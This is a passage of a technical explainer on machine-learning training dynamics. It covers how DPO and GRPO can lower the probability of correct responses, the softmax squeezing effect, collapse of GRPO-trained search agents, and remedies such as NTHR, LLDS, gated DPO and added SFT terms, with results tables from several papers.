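| None | 47.3 | 77.1 | 56.7 |
| DPO on pivotal tokens | 53.6 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
| DPO on full responses | 52.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| Both, pivotal tokens first | 56.1 | 80.4 | 75.4 |

Training on pivotal tokens helped more on the science and mathematics tests, while training on full responses helped more on ArenaHard, where a language model judges the answers. The two stages used different prompts and sources of responses, so the scores don't isolate the effect of removing shared words. The one-token theorem still applies to pivotal pairs, so training can raise a third token's probability while lowering the chosen token's.

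## Wrong solutions that share steps with right ones

Two solutions to a math problem can share all but their last few steps and still reach different answers. Developers often train models on such problems with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes solutions and a program checks the results. One widely used method compares correct and incorrect solutions much as DPO compares chosen and rejected responses, and it can hold down the probability of the correct ones in the same way.

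### Comparing answers within a group

The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, often eight. An answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. Comparing this reward with the rest of the group gives the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

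Training raises the log-probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a correct step or to the mistake. If the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
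|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare mistake on a problem the model nearly always solves gets the heaviest penalty. Such a mistake probably has a lot in common with the right answers.

Suppose a group of $K$ answers contains $m$ right and $n$ wrong ones, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability. The advantages are then $\sqrt{n/m}$ and $-\sqrt{m/n}$, and the update direction is

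$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i A_i\, g_i = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{right}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where the bars denote averages. The difference between the two averages is the same as the average of $g_c - g_r$ over every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one, and $g_c - g_r$ is the direction of a DPO step. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives this result and concludes that the two methods differ only in how much weight each pair gets. (The derivation ignores clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can move a token's probability.) Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, even attribute GRPO's success to this implicit contrast, and not to the accurate averages that large groups provide.

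GRPO therefore inherits gradient entanglement, so lowering a wrong answer's probability can lower a right answer's too.

### Right answers that barely gain

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for this effect and named it lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a correct answer $y^+$ if

$$\ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x) < \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x) + \epsilon$$

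where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, zero or greater. With $\epsilon = 0$, this is ordinary likelihood displacement for a single response. With a larger $\epsilon$, it also covers answers that gain a little probability when training should have given them more. The definition leaves the size of $\epsilon$ open, so "lazy" is a matter of degree.

They tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, and kept only the problems that had both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they started from the original model, made a single GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the right answers. In DeepSeek-1.5B, the right answers to a significant share of the problems became less likely. In the two Qwen models, the right answers to many problems became only very slightly more likely.

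They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero, so that the model learned only from right answers. The right answers now gained much more, often several times as much for the problems that had gained least. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, the right answers to some problems gained more when the model also learned from the wrong ones.

The problems with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One problem asked how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and gave 8 instead of 9. On another problem, DeepSeek-1.5B reached the correct result several times but kept rechecking it until it hit the length limit, so it got no reward. GRPO penalises every token of both answers.

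If a right and a wrong solution share identical steps and their advantages are of similar size, the updates on those steps nearly cancel, as they do for the shared opening of a preference pair. *DaGRPO* (2025) concludes from this that the model may ignore or "unlearn" valid patterns, but an update of zero can only explain why the model would ignore them.

The updates don't always cancel across a whole group. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and one of them shares a sound opening with all six wrong ones. Ignoring adjustments for length, the opening's net weight in the update is $1.73 - 6 \times 0.58$, or about −1.7, so it becomes less likely. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since only one of the seven answers with that opening was right, compared with two of eight in the whole group. But with so few samples, the difference could easily be luck.

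Deng and colleagues' theory covers steps that are similar but not identical. It extends Razin and colleagues' formula from preference pairs to a whole group of answers, so a right answer also benefits from its similarity to the other right answers. The resulting score weights the similarities by the advantages and keeps the coefficients that CHES sets to one.

Deng and colleagues used this score to rank 57 problems for DeepSeek-1.5B. Five of the ten highest-scoring problems were also among the ten whose right answers gained least, compared with fewer than two expected by chance. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 47 problems, the overlap was six out of ten.

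### Sparing the useful tokens

Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on tokens in wrong answers that support the right ones. For each token $l$ in a wrong answer, it computes

$$s_l = \sum_{k} b_{kl}\,\langle h^+_k, h^-_l\rangle$$

where $k$ runs over all the tokens of all the right answers in the group, and $b_{kl}$ compares prediction errors as before. If $s_l$ is large, penalising the token would lower the right answers' probability. The threshold comes from the right answers themselves. NTHR computes how strongly the tokens of each right answer support the group of right answers, and takes the lowest average. In the worked example about primes, many of the tokens above the threshold were words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

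In the single-update test, removing the penalty on these tokens increased the right answers' gain on every problem. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only a little. For full training runs, Deng and colleagues multiplied the penalty on the selected tokens by $2|0.5 - p|$, where $p$ is the share of right answers, so the penalty is zero when half the answers are right. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

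| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder problems | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The average rose every time, but some of the benchmarks are small. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 12.5 points on AMC, or five problems out of 40, while its total score on the other four benchmarks fell slightly. Plain GRPO more than doubled the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so lazy displacement at most slowed learning.

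Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 39.84 when trained on right answers alone, 1.3 points below its score with GRPO, even though this training had usually raised the right answers' probability more than GRPO had in the single-update test. It scored 40.00 when the penalty was reduced on all tokens in wrong answers. The benefit of NTHR therefore seems to depend on which tokens it penalizes less. NTHR adds about 22 seconds to a training step of nearly nine minutes.

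Later methods locate the mistake directly. *Cliff* (2026) uses a teacher model to find the first wrong step, then penalises only the text from there on and gives the valid steps before it a higher advantage. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) also uses feedback on individual steps to protect the correct steps at the start of a solution. Such feedback can conflict with the reward, though. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined GRPO with a teacher that guided every token, and found that the two pushed in opposite directions at about 40% of token positions.

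### Search agents that collapsed

Shared steps may do much more damage when a model uses tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), by the same lead author, studies Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters trained to answer factual questions with a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and either searches again or answers. The reward depends on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer. With plain GRPO, training collapsed within 300 training steps for all four models, and the reward dropped to zero.

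Signs of trouble appeared in the right answers' log-probability earlier than in the reward. In one run, the log-probability stayed flat and then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward kept rising. It then fell sharply and the gradients exploded. Deng and colleagues call this a "death spiral". As the model's confidence in its own text falls, its prediction errors grow. Each wrong answer then lowers the probability of similar right answers by more, which reduces the model's confidence further. The researchers advise developers to track both log-probabilities and reward during training.

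By step 140, about 60% of the wrong attempts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a right attempt. GRPO penalised those correct searches along with the wrong answers that followed. The log-probability of the first query also fell faster than that of the text written after the search results.

Two examples come from the questions whose right answers lost the most probability at that step. One question was who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League. In two attempts, the model sent nearly the same query and retrieved much the same passages. The attempt that ended with "North Queensland Cowboys" was rewarded, while the one that ended with "North Queensland" was penalised throughout. Most people would accept both answers, so the strict matching rule is part of the problem.

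The other question asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*. The right attempt searched once and answered "Sam-I-Am". The wrong one began with a long run of nonsense, failed to make a valid search, got an automatic correction, then searched and answered "The first-person narrator". Because the nonsense was long and improbable, it added many large penalties to the update. The collapse was already under way by then, so this case shows how the spiral may continue, not how it begins.

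The remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a good action less likely. An action here is one stretch of the model's own text, such as a query with the reasoning before it. Let $\Delta_k$ be the fall in the log-probability of its $k$-th token. The penalty is proportional to

$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big]\;\sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

If the log-probabilities of two tokens fall by 0.5 and 0.2 and that of a third rises by 0.3, the action has lost 0.4 overall, and the penalty counts only the two drops, which sum to 0.7. If the third rises by 0.9 instead, the action has gained 0.2 overall and there is no penalty. LLDS applies only to attempts with zero or positive advantage, so wrong answers can still become less likely.

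One model collapsed at about step 220 instead of 200 when this term had a weight of 0.01, and was still stable at step 500 when the weight was 0.2. The scores below are the share of answers that match exactly, averaged over seven question sets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
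| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The 3-billion-parameter base model reached 0.440 with a variant of LLDS that encouraged it to search more than once by putting less weight on the final answer. Deng and colleagues report a 45.2% gain, but that figure matches a baseline of 0.303, from training on only one of the two datasets. The gain over the table's baseline of 0.312 is 41%. The 7-billion-parameter base model gained 37.1%.

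The GRPO scores come from the best point before each collapse, so the comparison is fair to GRPO, but much of the gain may come from longer training. PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate how well an unfinished attempt will turn out, is more stable in this setting and scored 0.431 on the 7-billion-parameter base model. Because LLDS resists any fall in a good action's probability, whatever the cause, its success supports the view that falling log-probabilities drive the collapse but is weaker evidence that shared searches start it.

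### How this differs from training on fixed pairs

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) analyses SFT, DPO and GRPO in one framework, where an update on one response affects another depending on how similarly the model processes them. This applies to GRPO as well as to training on preference pairs, but GRPO samples new answers as the model changes instead of using a fixed set.

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the pair did not contain "Yes", so nothing in the loss directly opposed the rise in the probability of "Yes". Under GRPO, the model would soon produce "Yes", and a checker would mark it wrong. GRPO can therefore correct harmful displacement if the model still produces some right answers to compare with, though this correction was not enough in the search experiments. GRPO also samples fresh answers, so it penalises ones the model actually gives. This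 should reduce the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely output moves probability to an already likely one.

In the refusal experiment, a reward model had to prefer one response even when both were refusals. A checker instead gives two right answers the same reward, so GRPO does not have to make either one less likely. But the checker usually tests only the result, so GRPO treats the sound steps in a failed solution as wrong.

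### What wrong answers teach

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only by penalising its wrong answers. This is the opposite of dropping wrong answers from training, which a developer might do if penalising them holds back right ones. The table shows the percentage of problems in the MATH test set that the model solved at least once in a given number of tries.

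| Training | 1 try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

Training only on right answers improved the model's first-try accuracy but made its solutions less varied, so with 256 tries per problem it solved fewer problems than before training. Training only on wrong answers did almost as well as GRPO on the first try and kept the solutions as varied as before.

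Zhu and colleagues explain this with the softmax. Lowering a token's score raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If a model gives a wrong "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" 0.4 and "2" 0.1, then penalising "6" raises the score of "7" four times as much as that of "2". This helps if the model already favours the right answer, as a model trained heavily on mathematics often does. In their analysis, the penalty on a token with probability $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, so it hardly affects tokens that the model is almost sure of. This may protect many routine steps in a wrong solution.

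Weaker models may also need to learn from wrong answers. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with and without negative advantages. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct averaged 19.8 on five benchmarks before training, 25.6 after GRPO, which includes negative advantages, and 17.0 after learning from positive advantages alone. GRPO's lead was smaller for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (37.3 against 35.7) and for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (20.1 against 19.8).

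*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a reinforcement-learning method simpler than GRPO on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and a filter labelled "Remove all wrong" produced the largest gain in reward. This seems to point the other way, but the paper attributes GRPO's advantage over simpler methods mainly to discarding problems whose answers are all right or all wrong. That is a reason not to penalise wrong answers when there is no right one to compare them with, and GRPO already avoids doing so.

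## Rejected responses the model would never have written

In most of the cases so far, harm came from pairs whose two responses were similar. Pairs with very different responses can also cause harm if the model would almost never produce the rejected one. Off-policy data contains many such pairs. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced this failure to the softmax and named it the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely output, the most likely output gains probability and most others lose some.

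### Pushing down an unlikely token

Suppose a training step does nothing except lower the log-probability of one token $y$. If the step has size $\eta$, the tokens' scores change by

$$\Delta s_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta s_v = +\eta\, p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

The score of $y$ falls and the scores of the other tokens rise, with the most likely of them rising most, as in Zhu and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers. The table shows an example with a vocabulary of four tokens and a step of size 1. In the last column, the step pushes down A instead of D.

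| Token | Before | Change in score | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

When the step pushes down D, only A gains probability. B and C lose it even though their scores rise, because A's score rises by more. D had very little probability to begin with, so it loses only 0.008, while A gains 0.103. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. When the step pushes down A instead, B, C and D all gain.

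For a very small step, the log-probability of any other token $v$ changes in proportion to

$$p_v + p_y - \sum_u p_u^2$$

so a token gains only if its probability is above $\sum_u p_u^2 - p_y$. In the example this threshold is about 0.53, and only A is above it. If the model spreads its probability evenly, the threshold is zero and every other token gains. The more the model favours a single token, the higher the threshold. A small $p_y$ also keeps it high, which is why unlikely rejected tokens do the most damage. Ren and Sutherland proved that, for a step of any size, the pushed-down token always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains.

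They also simulated the effect with 50 possible outputs. When they pushed down the most likely output, the probability went to the other likely ones. When they pushed down an output with a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely output became more likely and even the next most likely ones fell sharply. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 outputs, and a language model's vocabulary is far larger.

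This calculation leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. At the first token where the two responses differ, the preceding text is the same in both. As long as the hidden embedding stays fixed, the two pushes then cancel for every token other than the chosen and rejected ones, so no squeezing happens there. After that point the texts differ, and the upward push no longer cancels the downward one. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate in that case, but they left the interaction between the two pushes for later work.

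*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes the process over many steps. In this analysis, the downward pushes enlarge the model's prediction errors, which grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. Squeezing is only one possible cause of likelihood displacement, though the paper treats the two as the same thing. OLMo-1B's shift from "No" to "Yes", for example, was caused by the movement of the hidden embedding instead.

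### Where the probability went in real models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences, and on 5,000 from UltraFeedback. During training, they tracked the log-probabilities of about a dozen kinds of text for 500 of the prompts. These included the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's paraphrases of both, answers to other prompts and random strings of words.

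During off-policy DPO, the rejected responses, paraphrases of both the chosen and rejected responses, and random strings of words all eventually became less likely. The probability of the rejected responses fell fastest, and their paraphrases fell faster than paraphrases of the chosen responses. Neither set of paraphrases appeared in the training data, so training on a response also affected similar texts. But this can't explain why random strings became less likely too, or where all the probability went.

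Ren and Sutherland went through each chosen response and recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position. DPO raised the sum of these from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, whereas SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90. The sum measures how much probability the model gives its most likely tokens. It isn't the log-probability of any one response, since the most likely token at a position can change during training and need not fit with the next one.

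Ren and Sutherland compared no SFT, one pass and ten passes before DPO, and found that with more SFT, the probabilities of responses fell faster during DPO. They attribute this to SFT making the model's predictions more concentrated and the rejected responses less likely, both of which strengthen squeezing. DPO undoing what SFT had taught could also explain part of the fall for chosen responses, but not why responses that SFT had never targeted fell faster too.

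Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may also explain why some models repeat themselves after preference training. A model that puts more and more probability on its most likely token at every position can get stuck repeating the same phrases. Their paper gives two examples but does not measure how repetition changes as squeezing gets worse.

### Training on the rejected responses first

If the trouble comes from lowering the probability of text that is already unlikely, one remedy is to make that text likely first. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. This SFT step teaches the model answers it is supposed to avoid, but DPO soon reverses that because it makes large updates on pairs the model can't yet tell apart.

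They tested this with Qwen1.5-1.8B on Anthropic-HH. For about 1,000 test prompts, two judge models compared the answers of a model trained on both chosen and rejected responses with those of a model trained with SFT on the chosen responses alone. The table shows how often the judges preferred the model trained on both.

| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
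| None | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model trained on both was slightly worse, as one would expect. After DPO it was better, although the judges disagreed about how much, and the 51.5% win rate could be due to chance. The log-probabilities fit the explanation. The model's confidence in its first choices dropped when DPO began, because those choices now included the rejected responses, and this confidence ended lower than in the ordinary procedure. Ren and Sutherland excluded broken, repetitive answers from the comparison but report that the new procedure produced fewer of them, so the win rates may understate its benefit.

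Running SFT on both responses before DPO did not work everywhere. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tried it on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH. Ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. With the added SFT, the log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 12.20. That of unrelated responses fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55, so the procedure weakened the squeezing but did not keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

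### Damping the push on unlikely responses

DPO keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response, even one that starts out likely. After enough steps, the response is as improbable as an off-policy one, and pushing it down further squeezes the distribution. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes this to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already tells apart from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the downward push often remains too strong.

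Mouiche and Bahi therefore weaken the push when the rejected response is already unlikely. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. If $s$ is 0.20, the gate is 0.99 and the pair trains almost as usual. At 0.10 the gate is 0.5, at 0.05 it is 0.08, and it never falls below 0.007. A second version sets $s$ to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, so that a few very unlikely tokens are enough to trigger it. It also uses a lower threshold of 0.005, which means the gate never falls below 0.44.

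The table shows changes in log-probability on Pythia-410M. DPO-Shift is an earlier method that weakens the rejected term on the same schedule for every pair.

| Training | Chosen | Unrelated responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | +14.81 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +1.30 | −3.86 | +8.90 |

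With either gate, the chosen responses gained a little probability and the unrelated ones lost far less. The margin grew less than under plain DPO, but the model still learned to separate chosen from rejected responses. DPO-Shift changed little, which suggests that it matters which pairs get the weaker push. The gate also keeps the upward push on the chosen response strong for longer, because it counts only part of the rejected response's fall and the loss therefore flattens out later. This may explain some of the gain. Losses that protect the chosen response directly can also stop its fall.

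Mouiche and Bahi repeated the test with four models on two datasets. With the gate, the chosen responses gained probability in all eight cases. Under plain DPO, the change ranged from −11.90 to +1.13. LLaMA-7B hardly showed the problem, while Qwen1.5-7B lost 6.24 on Anthropic-HH. Severe squeezing therefore doesn't always happen, and model size doesn't predict it.

There is much less evidence that gating improves the answers. Judge models preferred the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, 52.0% to 68.7% of the time. But Mouiche and Bahi used only 30 prompts, the same ones in every comparison, so the 32 wins are much weaker evidence than 32 independent wins would be.

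### Why rejected responses fall faster than chosen ones rise

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, described three tendencies of DPO. The rejected response falls faster than the chosen one rises, training turns into little more than suppression of the rejected response, and responses that appear in no pair gain probability. They derived the first two from the slope of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi^+$ for the chosen response and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one:

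$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability, $\pi^-$, as to an equal change in the chosen response's. As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, the loss's sensitivity to $\pi^-$ grows without limit if $\beta$ is below 1, and its sensitivity to the chosen response's probability approaches zero.

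This is less alarming than it sounds, because a change of 0.001 is enormous for a response with a probability of 0.0001 but minor for one with a probability of 0.1. Measured in log-probabilities, the two slopes are always equal and opposite, as the DPO gradient shows. Yan and colleagues also calculated the gradients token by token in an appendix and found them on the same scale, so they concede that DPO may not be numerically unstable for single tokens.

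An imbalance remains in the scores. The push on a token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.1 for a chosen token with probability 0.9, but 0.99 for a rejected token with probability 0.01. So the push weakens as training makes chosen tokens likely, but not as it makes rejected tokens unlikely. This helps explain why rejected responses often have the longer gradient, a condition that Yuan and colleagues showed is necessary for both responses to become less likely.

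To test the third tendency, Yan and colleagues trained a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, two of which never appeared in any pair. The chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it, and the two unseen responses gained. They describe this as random dispersion, whereas squeezing implies that the probability goes to the most likely output. Two unseen responses are too few to show which description is right. Ren and Sutherland's measurements on language models support squeezing, at least for single tokens.

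### The case for a model's own responses

The softmax gives a reason to prefer on-policy pairs. Suppose the model in the four-token example samples the token to be pushed down. It picks A 70% of the time, which lowers A's score by 0.30, and another token 30% of the time, which raises A's score by 0.70. The average change is $0.7 \times (-0.30) + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 0$, and the same holds for B, C and D. Off-policy text may seldom contain the model's most likely token, in which case that token's score rises at almost every step. In practice the cancellation isn't exact, because a judge compares several samples and rejects a worse one, not a random one.

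Yan and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy pairs on mathematics problems. For the on-policy pairs, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For the off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and the rejected ones came from a Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of answers that got full marks from GPT-4.

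| Chosen | Rejected | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Rejected responses from Qwen made the smaller model perform worse than it did without DPO, as we would expect from the squeezing effect. The larger model was not harmed and did nearly as well on fully off-policy pairs as on its own pairs. Pairing the dataset's solutions with rejected responses from Baichuan2-33B brought almost no benefit to either model. Developers who pair a reference solution with the model's own mistake, a practice Yan and colleagues describe as common in industry, may therefore gain little from it.

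The 13-billion-parameter model wrote none of these responses. Yan and colleagues reused the larger model's solutions because the smaller one couldn't produce enough good ones. They justified this by arguing that the two models had the same training data and similar outputs. The clearest result in the table is therefore about responses to which the model assigns high probability, whether or not it wrote them.

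*CroCo* (2026) found a similar gap in preference training across languages. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on responses from the smaller model aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The gap appeared regardless of which other model supplied the responses, so *CroCo* argues that it isn't explained by a smaller model writing worse responses.

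By contrast, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that training on a model's own responses is not always effective and that responses from a more distant source sometimes work better. It concludes that the diversity and quality of the responses also matter, and that the mismatch between the data and the model may not be the main factor.

Another drawback of on-policy sampling is that two responses from the same model are often alike. Ren and Sutherland found a hint of this when they trained a model on one ChatGPT response and measured the effect on others. The model treated all of ChatGPT's responses as very similar, however different their content. If a model's own responses are alike in the same way, on-policy sampling avoids the squeezing problem but introduces the similarity problem. The pairs of two refusals with which Razin and colleagues weakened their models'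 safety training are an example. Sampling many responses and pairing the best with the worst should help, because it leaves a difference for the model to learn while keeping both responses likely. Yan and colleagues did this and also discarded problems where all eight solutions were equally good or bad.

On-policy pairs also go out of date as the model changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a remedy, sampling each new batch from the current model. This requires a judge throughout training, which can be expensive (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, 2025). A cheaper compromise is to generate a batch of on-policy pairs before training starts and mix it with existing off-policy data.

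### What pushing down may be good for

Pushing down rejected responses does much harm, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, found evidence that it also does some good. They point out that the squeezing analysis covers a single step with no upward push, while DPO pushes chosen responses up and rejected ones down over thousands of steps.

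They split the DPO gradient into its upward and downward halves and checked at many points in training which half was moving the model towards its final answers. To do this, they let the fully trained model answer prompts that it had not seen in training. Then they went back to earlier versions of the model and computed

$$\delta = \big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}},\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{half}} \big\rangle$$

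where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on those final answers and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{half}}$ is one half of the DPO loss. If $\delta$ is positive, a step on that half alone makes the final answers more likely.

Pythia-2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback. On new prompts from the same dataset, the upward half accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the downward half did not clearly move it towards them. On prompts from Anthropic-HH, which the training data did not cover, the upward half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the downward half moved it away. Later the two swapped roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change, with the downward half moving it towards its final answers only late in training.

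Wang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT to tasks outside its training data. The measurement alone can't show that, because it uses the model's final answers as the target whether or not they are good. The Anthropic-HH prompts were also requests for help, much like those in UltraFeedback, so they are only a mild test of generalisation.

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues removed the downward push early in training, when it was moving the model away from its final answers. This lowered the model's win rate, so the downward push seems to have been useful even then, perhaps because it kept the upward push from moving the model too far. Removing the upward push late in training also lowered the win rate.

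They then tried a schedule that at first mostly pushes chosen responses up, then gradually shifts to pushing rejected responses down. It beat standard DPO on AlpacaEval for Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3-8B, averaged over three runs each. The schedule pushes down hardest late in training, when rejected responses are least likely and, according to the squeezing analysis, should be pushed down least. Wang and colleagues tuned their settings for stable training, and the late pushes may do more good than harm with a milder form of DPO.

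## Holding up the chosen response by changing the loss

Wang and colleagues' schedule changes when training pushes chosen responses up and rejected ones down. Other repairs change how hard it pushes them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, offer a simple way to compare these repairs. If a loss depends only on the log-probabilities of the two responses, each training step moves the parameters along

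$$w^+ g_c - w^- g_r$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are again the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. The model and the data determine the gradients, so the loss controls only the weights $w^+$ and $w^-$. In DPO the two weights are always equal. When the gradients have a positive inner product, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls if

$$\frac{\langle g_c, g_r\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2} \;<\; \frac{w^+}{w^-} \;<\; \frac{\|g_r\|^2}{\langle g_c, g_r\rangle}$$

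DPO made both responses less likely in the earlier pair, which had squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. To make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, the ratio $w^+/w^-$ has to lie between 1.25 and 1.8. The table fixes $w^-$ at 1.

| $w^+/w^-$ | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 |

The range shrinks as the gradients become more alike. Their cosine similarity here is 0.83, but at 0.99 the ratio would have to stay between 1.485 and 1.515, which is hardly possible in a noisy training run. Changing the loss therefore helps least with the most similar pairs.

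### Rewarding the chosen response directly

The most common fix adds an SFT term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, to the loss. This increases $w^+$ by $\lambda$ and leaves $w^-$ unchanged. Shi and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4 both used an SFT term. Adding the term also kept refusal rates from falling on SORRY-Bench.

The right $\lambda$ changes during training, because DPO's weights shrink as the margin grows while $\lambda$ stays fixed. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.025$, the ratio is 1.5 at the start and about 2.2 once the margin has grown by 13. If the gradients stay as in the example, training then makes both responses more likely. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with CPO, a DPO variant that has an SFT term and no reference model. Its ratio often reached or exceeded the upper limit, and both responses tended to become more likely.

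Results on mathematics conflict. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), several rounds of DPO with an SFT term raised a model's accuracy from 55.6% to 81.6%. Without the term, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell, especially if the model had already gone through SFT on them. But the accuracy gain came from the whole procedure, including the repeated rounds, so it can't be credited to the SFT term alone.

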